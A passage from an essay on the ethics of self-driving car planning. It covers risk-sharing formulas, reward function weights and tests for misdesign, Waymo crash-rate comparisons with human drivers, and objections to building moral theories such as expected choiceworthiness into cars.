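| Steer towards the cyclist | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.090 |

The car steers towards the cyclist, mainly because this spreads the risk more evenly. It would hit the barrier only if the weight on average risk were more than 24 times the weight on equality. Equal weights here make the choice depend almost entirely on equality, even though they may sound neutral.

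Equality can also count in favour of an action that helps nobody. Suppose the car had a fourth option that gave all three people a 16% chance of dying. It would score 0.160, which is better than the barrier's 0.167, even though it would be worse for the pedestrian and the cyclist and no better for the passenger. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. A designer can avoid the result by giving equality less weight, but the formula doesn't determine how much less.

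Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 simulated scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. Some scenes came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They gave equal weight to all the principles they tested. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

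They then looked at the 100 highest risks that arose for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard one did. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users faced much less risk under the ethical one, especially pedestrians and cyclists. This suggests that a car can protect people outside it while adding little risk for its passengers.

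The simulated crashes provide weaker evidence. Total harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The other road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised this planner's use of established ethical principles. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* summarises their comment as saying that some of the principles have been taken out of context and that some can directly oppose each other. The weights exist to settle conflicts between principles, so the second objection is not decisive. The first is more serious, because Rawls was concerned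 with people's prospects under the basic institutions of a society, whereas *J*_M picks out the greatest harm that could occur in one crash, even if that harm is extremely unlikely.

### Risk from other people's point of view

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* adds the objection that the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues considers risk only as the car estimates it. A car usually has its planned path to work from, but a driver whose blind spot it is passing through may not know where it is about to go.

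The planner in the 2026 paper estimates two risks for every other road user. The first is the car's risk from a collision with that person, given the car's uncertainty about what they will do. The second is that person's risk from a collision with the car, given their uncertainty about what the car will do. An egoistic setting minimises the first kind of risk, an altruistic setting minimises the second, and a collective setting minimises the average of the two.

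The researchers used 683 scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on an American highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two, assuming in turn that other road users had low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one increased the car's own risk score by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the score of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%.

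In one scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective one waited. But the collective car was not always more cautious. In merging traffic, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to take a larger gap when they could not.

The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective setting did. At T-junctions where others were very uncertain about the car, it also travelled an average of only 46 metres along its route under the altruistic setting, compared with about 52 metres under the other two. So even a designer who cares most about people outside the car has a reason to consider the people in it.

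These percentages measure the planner's own risk scores, not injuries. The researchers had to assign the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. As in the earlier study, the other vehicles did not react.

Like minimising expected harm, the collective setting adds up risks regardless of how evenly they are spread. A car with this setting would hit the barrier if its estimates matched the numbers in the invented example. The setting also leaves out collisions between two other road users. If a motorcyclist were skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians, as in Keeling's case, the car would have no reason to drive into the motorcyclist, but only because the designers had left the pedestrians' deaths out of the calculation.

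### A motorcyclist with a helmet

Goodall describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose the rider with the helmet would have a 30% chance of dying and the other a 50% chance.

A car that minimises expected harm would hit the rider with the helmet. It would do the same under Leben's rule, because the lowest chance of survival is then 70% instead of 50%. The equality term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner also favours hitting him, if its estimates of harm take the helmet into account, because a 30% risk leaves a smaller gap between the two riders' risks than a 50% risk would. These rules gave different results for the pedestrian and the cyclist, but here they all penalise a rider for protecting himself.

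One worry is that riders would stop wearing helmets. Philosophical Disquisitions considers a similar worry about Leben's rule and says it is probably overstated, because these dilemmas are rare and precautions help in all other situations. This seems right, but it does not answer the complaint about fairness, because the rider with the helmet can still say that the car hit him because he had been careful.

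The generalisation test does not clearly help him either. If every car targeted riders with helmets and everyone stopped wearing them, the policy would fail because there would be no such riders left to target. But if people kept wearing helmets because such crashes were rare, the policy could pass the test. The test can detect a self-defeating policy, but this one might be unfair without being self-defeating.

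A designer could discount the risk to the rider without a helmet, on the grounds that he is partly responsible for it. With the numbers above, the car would hit him instead once the discount exceeded 40%. Evans and colleagues point out that the discount may seem to punish people for breaking the law. The rider may also have done nothing to cause the crash, even if he is partly responsible for how badly it hurts him.

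Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to leave helmets out of the decision, although they clearly affect the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does this in effect, because its formula for harm does not include helmets. If a car ignored the helmets and hit each rider half the time, the average chance of death would be 40% instead of 30%. That increase seems acceptable to avoid using people's precautions against them, given how rarely a car would face the choice.

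But designers can't ignore every difference in protection. A person in a car is much better protected than a cyclist, so it seems right for a planner to give the cyclist more room. The relevant difference between a car and a helmet may be that the car endangers other people. If so, it is fair to ask people in cars to accept some extra risk to protect cyclists, but not to ask the same of a motorcyclist because he wore a helmet.

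In some cases, a constraint against shifting danger makes it unnecessary to compare the two riders. If one rider is directly ahead of the car and the other is beside it, the car must not steer into the second rider, regardless of which one has the helmet.

### What the car would have to know

All these rules need information that a car may not have. Suppose that in the invented example the passenger's chance of dying at the barrier is 18%, not 16%, and everything else stays the same. This increase of two percentage points raises the barrier's total from 0.18 to 0.20, so a car minimising the total would now steer towards the cyclist, where the total is 0.19.

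Leben's rule is less sensitive here, because the cyclist's risk would have to rise from 9% to more than 16% before the car chose the barrier. That depends on the numbers in this case. In the case of the four pedestrians and the wall, a change of a few percentage points could reverse the choice.

Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that a car could get reasonable survival figures from records of past crashes. That is plausible for averages, but survival in a particular crash also depends on how people are sitting and how strong each vehicle is. Evans and colleagues concede that estimates of harm will remain uncertain for such reasons.

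They use their thresholds for severe injury to illustrate the problem. For a pedestrian, the threshold is a change in speed of 6.94 metres per second. For people in vehicles, it ranges from 5.56 when the impact is on the driver's side to 10.56 when it is from behind. The vehicle figures come from crashes involving front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55 who were wearing seat belts, but a self-driving car may be unable to tell whether people in another vehicle are wearing theirs. The pedestrian figure comes from a different study with a different injury scale, so the thresholds are not strictly comparable. An error of one metre per second could also move the estimate for a pedestrian from 6.5, below the threshold, to 7.5, above it.

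Errors in perception are another problem. Geisslinger and colleagues included uncertainty about where other road users would go, but not about whether the car had detected and located them correctly.

Random errors also affect some rules more than others. When a car adds up many people's risks, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, but a rule based on the highest individual risk tends to pick out an overestimate. If five people each face a true risk of 5% and the car's estimates vary between 3% and 7%, the highest estimate will probably be close to 7%. The more people an action affects, the more such a rule will tend to exaggerate the danger to the worst-off person.

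Designers could respond by making the car brake in its lane unless another action is clearly better. Davnall recommends braking partly because it needs the least information. If the car could steer only when that would reduce the total risk by at least 0.05, it would brake in the example, because steering into the barrier would reduce the total risk by only 0.03. The pedestrian would then face a 20% chance of dying, although the car's best estimate was that steering would reduce this to 2%. If the required reduction were 0.02, the car would hit the barrier.

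## Setting the numbers and testing what they imply

Designers who agree on a rule still have to choose its numbers, such as how large a reduction in risk justifies steering. Most of the numbers in a cost or reward function are weights, which put injuries, seconds of delay, jerk and broken traffic rules on one scale.

*DriveMind* (2025) describes an earlier reward function that typically gives collisions a weight of 10, lane keeping 2, speed 1 and steering 0.5. The collision weight is the largest, but the penalty for a collision applies once, while the car earns the reward for speed at every step. If driving at the desired speed earned one point every tenth of a second, one second of driving would offset the penalty for a collision.

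Leaving an effect out gives it a weight of zero, so designers can't avoid the problem that way. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine publications whose reward functions left out comfort. Such a function doesn't reward a car for braking gently. If it also left out traffic law, it wouldn't reward the car for stopping at a red light when the junction was empty.

Designers also have to decide how to measure each effect. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) considers the obvious measure of progress, the share of the route completed. Under this measure, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi, since being stranded halfway can be worse than not setting out.

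### Money as the common unit

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every effect in money, so that the software can add the effects up without separate weights. A drive's score would then be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects. If the sum covered only the company's profit, a pedestrian's injury would count only as much as it cost the company.

Governments already put a price on small risks of death, and economists call this price the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $116 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $11.6 million, which was the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020.

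We can use this figure to decide how fast a car should approach the crossing with a poor view, where slowing down adds two seconds to the trip and reduces the chance of killing someone by one in a billion. The reduction in risk is worth 1.16 cents. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, two seconds cost 1.11 cents, so the car should slow down. With two passengers the delay costs 2.22 cents, so the car should not slow down. This ignores non-fatal injuries, which would strengthen the case for slowing down. Someone who thinks all benefits and harms add up may accept that a fuller car should take more risks with pedestrians, but the pedestrian could reasonably object that her safety should not depend on how many passengers the car is carrying.

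The value of a statistical life also depends on what people can afford. If a company used each neighbourhood's own willingness to pay, its cars would take more care around pedestrians in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Using one figure for everyone avoids this, but that choice relies on a belief in equal treatment, which doesn't follow from what people would pay. The figure comes from what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not from a price at which anyone would agree to die, so it may be a poor guide when a car is about to hit a particular person.

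It is harder to put a dollar value on breaking traffic law. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties include fines, time in court and sometimes prison, but none of these covers the harm to other people. Suppose speeding would save a passenger one minute, worth 33 cents, and carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $200 fine. The expected fine is 20 cents, so the car should speed unless the added danger is valued at more than 13 cents. This calculation treats the fine as a fee for permission to speed. A designer who thinks the law has authority of its own needs to give breaking it a much larger negative weight or make obeying it a constraint.

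Comfort has no obvious price either. A passenger may be frightened when a car brakes later than she expected, even if it was always going to stop in time. Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers to rate their rides, but suggest that whether people use the service again might be better evidence, since ratings can be biased.

### Eight tests for a reward function

Knox and colleagues developed eight tests that designers can apply before trusting a reward function, most of which also work for cost functions. They applied the tests to 19 publications on training cars with rewards and examined 10 in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them.

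1. **Does the function reward a way of driving instead of a result?** Engineers add such rewards, known as reward shaping, to speed up learning. At least 13 of the 19 publications did this. One penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.
2. **Does it rank drives as people would?** If nearly everyone agrees that one drive is better than another, it should get the higher score.
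3. **How much risk does it tolerate?** Designers can calculate this and compare it with the risk that people accept.
4. **Does the trained car exploit a loophole?** A car that earns points for forward movement might drive in circles. Designers can score a suspicious drive with and without the bad behaviour to see whether the function encourages it.
5. **Is an effect missing?** The function is indifferent to anything it does not measure.
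6. **Does it count an effect twice?** A collision penalty and a charge for repairs may both include the same dented bumper.
7. **Did the designers adjust it until the car drove well?** All eight research groups that described their process had done so.
8. **Have they described the whole training problem?** Only one of the 10 publications fully specified the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

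Failing any of the first four tests reveals a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning. The warning about trial and error is especially relevant to value specification. If engineers raise the collision penalty from 10 to 20 because the car then learns faster, the new number reflects what suited one learning algorithm in one set of scenes, not a judgment that a collision is twice as bad as they had thought.

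### The risk that a formula accepts

Knox and colleagues tested how the functions ranked drives by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. The researchers had enough information to score both cases under nine of the 10 functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

Penalties for waiting can make a crash score better than staying stopped. Abouelazm and colleagues describe reward functions that subtract points for every time step or for standing still. If a car loses one point for each second it waits and 100 for a crash, then a car stuck behind an obstacle for more than 100 seconds would have lost fewer points by driving into it at the start.

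A function can rank the two drives correctly and still accept far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues calculate its indifference point, the level of risk at which driving and staying parked get the same score. Let *G* be the total score of a drive and *p* the probability that the car completes its trip. At the indifference point,

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(completed) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

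Suppose staying parked scores 0, completing a 10-kilometre trip scores 1 and crashing halfway scores −100. Then

0 = *p* − 100(1 − *p*)

so *p* is 100/101, which means 100 completed trips for every crash. The distance driven per crash is

[*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5] × trip length = (100 + 0.5) × 10 km = 1,005 km

The 0.5 accounts for the half of the route that the car covers on the trip that ends in a crash. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked under this function for any car that crashes less than once per 1,005 kilometres.

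Human drivers do much better than that. American vehicles were in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, or one per 490,000 kilometres, according to figures cited on Waymo's safety data page. To require 500,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would have to set the score for a crash to about −50,000.

The other scores matter as much as the penalty. If staying parked scored −1 instead of 0, the required distance would fall from 1,005 kilometres to 500. If the trip were one kilometre long and still earned 1 point, the required distance would be about 100 kilometres. A designer who gave short and long trips the same reward would accept more crashes per kilometre on short trips, probably without meaning to.

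All nine functions allowed a higher crash rate than that of a legally drunk 16-to-17-year-old American. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, so the benchmark is rough. But even the most cautious function allowed a crash rate 2,000 times as high.

These results are several years old, and they concern research systems, not cars in service. One of the functions was for a racing video game, where the standards of a public road don't apply. The 10 publications examined closely were also chosen arbitrarily. The review is good evidence that researchers often gave collisions too little weight, but it doesn't show how any company's taxis drive.

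Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. A car that crashes constantly early in training may learn that the best policy is not to move. *DriveMind* reports that systems trained only on penalties settled at speeds close to zero. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers could start with a car that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. The small penalty would then be a temporary training aid, and the final reward function would still reflect how bad the designers think a crash is.

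An indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash. A car with a penalty of 100 still loses points whenever it crashes, and may learn to avoid nearly all crashes if it can do so without giving up many points elsewhere. The penalty matters when driving more safely does mean giving up points. A gain of a tenth of a point, perhaps from arriving earlier, is worth an extra 0.1% chance of a crash if the penalty is 100, but only about 0.0002% if the penalty is 50,000.

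The right indifference point is debatable. Society lets sober 16-year-olds drive although they crash more often than older people, so it apparently accepts more risk than the average driver creates. Knox and colleagues use the ban on drunk driving as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. A company might still have good reasons to demand much more of a machine than society demands of a teenager learning to drive.

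### Reward design since the review

Researchers still use many kinds of reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping a safe time gap, penalties for jittery steering and small bonuses for every step without a collision. A parked car would earn that last bonus indefinitely, so other terms have to make driving score higher than staying parked.

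Some recent reward functions penalize some crashes more than others. *How to Brake?* (2025) uses one for emergency braking with one vehicle ahead and another behind. The collision penalty grows with the difference in speed, and each of the two collisions has its own weight, so the designer can set how bad it is to be hit from behind compared with hitting the vehicle in front. Other weights balance harm against the risk of a collision and the smoothness of the ride.

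Others still use a single penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) evaluates 3.2 seconds of driving at a time and gives a score of −5 if the car hits anything or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre. Hitting a pedestrian therefore scores the same as running onto an empty verge. The car also loses credit for any later driving, so the full penalty for a crash is more severe than −5, but this additional loss does not depend on who was hurt either.

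*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that a car learned to drive safely even when the explicit penalty for a crash was zero. A model that handles images and language helped to score the situations leading up to a collision. A crash still carried an implicit penalty, because the car lost whatever reward it would have earned by driving on. That penalty is smaller near the end of a trip than near the beginning, although the victim's injuries may be the same.

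Other researchers rank the car's goals, as nuTonomy did with its rules. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) puts avoiding collisions and staying on the road first, followed by risk reduction, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Some still use weighted sums. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) adds three terms, one of which rewards a path for being close to a safe example and far from a dangerous one.

The indifference calculation is still useful for recent work. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* gives a car 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Taken alone, with 0 for staying parked, these numbers make a 10-kilometre trip worthwhile for a car that hits one pedestrian every 11 kilometres:

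(15/25 + 0.5) × 10 km = 11 km

The real system also has other rewards and ethical constraints, so nobody should expect it to drive like that. But the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is only 1.5 times the penalty for damaging a vehicle, and it is the same as the penalty for leaving the road, 15 points. Designers who disagree with these relative penalties have to make sure some other part of the system corrects them.

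### Crash rates of cars in service

Outsiders can rarely see the weights in a commercial self-driving car, but they can see some of the results. American companies have to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA. They do not have to report mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. The figures below therefore can't be used to judge how safe other companies' cars are.

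Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to a Waymo statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Much Safer* (2025), Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

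Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers, it reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Its researchers calculated the human rate from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

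In *Rise of the machines*, which has been submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared the crash rates of automated cars and human drivers for IIHS. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Companies must report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers often don't, so counting them all would have made automated cars look worse than human drivers. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The difference ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo had driven little and the rates were about the same.

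The researchers relied on judgement, but a rough check suggests that this did not distort the total much. They judged 159 of the 736 crashes definitely or possibly reportable. According to the federal records, police were involved in about 180, including some that the researchers had judged too minor to report.

The two comparisons give quite different pictures for people outside cars:

| Crashes involving | Waymo: injury crashes to June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Teoh and colleagues: reportable crashes, 2021–24 | Rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) |
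|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 1 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |

The cyclist figure from Teoh and colleagues is 19% above the human rate, but it rests on three crashes, compared with about 2.5 expected at the human rate. The interval runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. Waymo's figures cover over five times the distance and show a large reduction. They are the better evidence on cyclists, although the company produced them. Anyone can check Waymo's crash counts against the federal reports and repeat its calculations with the data it publishes.

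Deaths are too rare for a separate comparison, and Waymo does not yet publish one. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six over 271 million miles, and a difference of two or three crashes would change the result considerably.

Empty cars are another complication, because they have no passenger to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that nobody was aboard in 52% of driverless crashes, and estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. Empty cars can't explain most of the fall in crash rates, though. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

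Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human benchmark is also an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The careful-driver standard in British law requires more than beating this average. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, and 92% fewer than drivers in general. Older vehicles are therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference, but the drivers of recent cars also include drunk and distracted people.

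Road conditions remain a problem for all these comparisons. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. The researchers didn't know how far people drove on such roads, so they couldn't adjust for this. Waymo's adjustment by district helps, but it doesn't account for the time of day, and none of the cities compared gets much snow.

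### Who benefits from a lower total

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would not show that a fleet shares risk fairly. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 60 people in cars, 25 pedestrians and 15 cyclists each year, and the driverless fleet that replaces them injures 10 people in cars, 10 pedestrians and 20 cyclists. The total falls from 100 to 40, but a third more cyclists get hurt. Someone who cycles everywhere is worse off, and the benefit to people in cars does not compensate her.

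Suppose the company could give cyclists more room, but this would cause more crashes between cars, and the fleet would then injure 22 people in cars, 10 pedestrians and 10 cyclists. The total would be 42 instead of 40, but every group would be safer than it was with human drivers. A company that minimised total injuries would reject the change. I think most people choosing for a whole city would want it, since it seems reasonable to accept two more injuries to avoid putting cyclists at greater risk for everyone else's safety.

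Waymo's figures show no sign that cyclists are losing in this way. Injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists alike, but the size of the drop varied by crash type and city. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%. The overall reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

Uneven safety gains are not necessarily unfair. Rear-end crashes may have fallen less because the driver behind usually causes them, and Waymo's software can't control that driver. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. To show unfairness, a critic would need to know what else the designers could have done. Crash rates don't provide that information, because they compare the fleet with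 human drivers rather than with the same fleet under different weights. If gentler braking would have protected the drivers behind without making anyone else much worse off, those drivers have a complaint even though they are safer than before.

The records also leave out much of what a critic would need. NHTSA's reports give the worst injury in each crash, but not how many people were hurt. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car. This is a sensible way to measure overall safety, but it can hide a shift of injuries from passengers to people in other vehicles.

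A person's yearly risk depends on how much traffic is around them as well as on the crash rate per mile. If driverless cars have 18% of the human rate of injury crashes per mile, they reduce the total number of injury crashes as long as more than 18 of every 100 miles they drive replace human driving. But they may replace human driving in one district and add traffic in another, so people who live beside a depot could see more crashes even as the city as a whole became safer.

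Categories such as "pedestrian" can also hide differences. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. One crash is not enough to show that the cars are worse at avoiding children than adults, but Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes are too few to compare by age, so it is unclear whether children have benefited as much as adults.

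## Objections to building a moral theory into cars on the road

Crash records may eventually show whether driverless cars have benefited children as much as adults, but not how much extra care designers should take to protect children. A moral theory might settle this, and designers could build one into the software so that the car ranks its options by, for example, total harm or the strength of each person's complaint. Many people think building one in would be a mistake, even if they accept that designers have to set some priorities.

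Critics raise eight main objections to building a moral theory into cars. Several are good reasons to keep a complete theory out of a car. But a car without one still distributes risk among the people around it, so leaving the theory out may only hide the problem.

### Disagreement between moral theories

No moral theory is generally accepted, so a company that built utilitarianism into its cars would be imposing it on people who reject it, as Gabriel warns. The theory might also be wrong. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, finds hardly anyone who recommends simply applying the theory one believes despite the disagreement.

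People who disagree about moral theories will also disagree about how cars should drive. A utilitarian and a contractualist may want different passing distances, and the car has to keep some distance. If its engineers never discuss the theories, one side still gets its way, and the other may never find out why. Leaving the theory out hides the disagreement, although it means the company doesn't have to accept everything else that utilitarianism implies.

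Designers can look for principles that everyone accepts, or for a fair compromise such as a vote. Another option, described by Robinson, is to treat moral disagreement as evidence that nobody knows which theory is right, and to design machines that act under moral uncertainty.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that designers should make machines "fundamentally uncertain about morality". According to Robinson, Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim also favour this approach. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) summarises Bogosian's argument that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and that any one of so many competing theories is unlikely to be right.

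The best-known rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) develops at length. An act's choiceworthiness is how good or bad it is according to a particular theory. A credence is a degree of confidence in a theory, from 0 to 1. The rule multiplies each theory's score for an act by the credence in that theory, then adds up the results:

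EC(*a*) = *c*₁*t*₁(*a*) + *c*₂*t*₂(*a*) + … + *c*ₙ*t*ₙ(*a*)

In the invented case of the pedestrian in the road and the cyclist nearby, braking leads to 0.21 expected deaths. Steering towards the cyclist leads to 0.19, but gives her a 9% chance of dying when she was in no danger before. In this example, the designers have a credence of 0.8 in a utilitarian theory, under which each act scores −100 per expected death, and 0.2 in a duty-based theory, under which the only thing that counts against an act is shifting danger onto uninvolved people.

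| Action | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | −21 | 0 | −16.8 |
| Steer towards the cyclist | −19 | −9 | −17.0 |

The car brakes, although its designers are 80% confident in the utilitarian theory, which favours steering. It does so because braking is only slightly worse than steering on that theory, while steering is much worse than braking on the duty-based theory. The car would steer only if the designers' confidence in the duty-based theory fell below about 18%.

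### Comparing values between theories

The weak point in this calculation is the −9. Neither theory specifies how many expected deaths are as bad as one violated duty, so the designers have to choose the scale. Multiplying all the duty-based scores by ten would not change which action ranks highest under that theory, but the car would then brake even if the designers had only a 3% credence in the theory. Dividing the scores by ten instead would make the car brake only if that credence was above 69%. An absolute prohibition makes the problem worse, because violating it would score minus infinity, and any credence above zero would then determine what the car does.

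In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) study how a theory given little credence can determine a decision. They imagine a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two burning rooms. The right room contains one person, and the left has a 50% chance of containing four. The utilitarian scores are −1 for going left and −2 for going right, while the duty-based scores are −10,000 and −1,000. With a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in the duty-based theory, the weighted scores are −100.99 for going left and −11.98 for going right, so the robot goes right even though utilitarianism favors going left.

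One proposal is to use a weighted median instead of an average, which would send the robot left. With only two theories, however, the median always matches the one with more than half the credence. A car using it would ignore a duty-based theory with a credence of 49%, however seriously an action violated it. The proposal also assumes that the theories share a scale, so it doesn't solve the problem of comparing them.

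Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that a machine's credences in moral theories should depend on the situation. A machine with little time to calculate should rely less on a theory that requires it to predict consequences, and one in a situation its rules were not written for should rely less on rules. In their car example, people have judged that a car in a tunnel should crash into the wall and kill its passenger to save three pedestrians. But a real tunnel might be wide enough for the car to slide along the wall instead, which could injure the passenger and seriously injure the nearest pedestrian. Crashing head-on would then arguably go beyond what morality requires, so the utilitarian recommendation to do so should get less weight.

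Szabo and Modgil let a machine's credence in each moral theory differ between actions, and show that the machine may then choose an action that scores lower than the alternative under every theory. Suppose waiting behind a cyclist scores 2 and passing scores 1 under one theory, while waiting scores 10 and passing 9 under another, so that waiting is better under both. If the credence in the second theory is 0.1 for waiting and 0.5 for passing, the weighted average is 2.8 for waiting and 5 for passing, so the car passes. Szabo and Modgil think this is a version of a known statistical paradox and not necessarily a fault. But the car's company would find the choice hard to defend to an injured cyclist, because it would have to admit that waiting scored higher under every theory it used.

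Someone also has to set the credences. Szabo and Modgil treat the credence in each theory as the share of people who support it, but 60% support for a theory doesn't make it 60% likely to be true. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining moral considerations from combining people's views, and basing credences on popularity confuses the two.

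It seems more useful for engineers to consider moral uncertainty when they design the car than to program a formula for it into the car. If waiting longer behind cyclists is much better on one plausible theory and only slightly worse on another, engineers have a good reason to make the car wait, even if they can't say exactly how value on one theory compares with value on the other.

### Reducing judgement to rules

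A good driver can tell when a rule doesn't fit. Szabo and Modgil mention the familiar example of a park that bans vehicles, where an ambulance should still drive in to reach an injured person. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) explains that software struggles with this because the meaning of an abstract principle depends on context, so programmers can implement it only in a reduced form with one clear interpretation.

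A designer might turn "give cyclists enough room" into the rule "leave 1.5 metres", but a car that follows this rule could still soak a cyclist. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* that cyclists may also care about noise and splashing water.

A single score for each outcome may also leave something out. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reports this criticism from Hansson and gives an example. A trip to Hawaii is clearly worth more than an apple, but it is unclear how much more, and offering 1,001 apples instead of 1,000 might not make the apples any more tempting.

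These are real limits, but they apply to any driving software. A neural network trained on human driving also turns every scene into numbers, and it doesn't understand why a driver once gave a cyclist extra room. Without a moral theory, the car still lacks a driver's judgement, and the decisions are left to whoever chose the recordings and the weights. Because of these limits, people do need to keep reviewing the rules.

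### Whether a machine can have ethics

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues argue that a machine cannot make ethical decisions because it is not a moral agent. It processes symbols without knowing what they mean. Labelling a picture "cat" doesn't teach a machine what a cat is, and no formula can give it an understanding of dignity. They worry that people who see such machines as moral agents will hold them responsible for what happens.

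This seems right about present cars, but it doesn't make their settings morally neutral. Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but the women still have grounds to complain. Designers therefore have to limit what such a machine may do to people, whether or not we call the limits "ethics".

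Their own proposal includes many of the settings that other people call ethical. It uses the Ethical Valence Theory, with its claims, ratings of people and moral profiles, and they describe the aim as "tactical ethics", which means making the car's decisions match what people morally expect. They also say that in normal driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. This is too optimistic about the car between the cyclist and the lorry. Even in normal driving, their reward function weights the car's closeness to each road user by that person's rating, so it treats these claims as competing.

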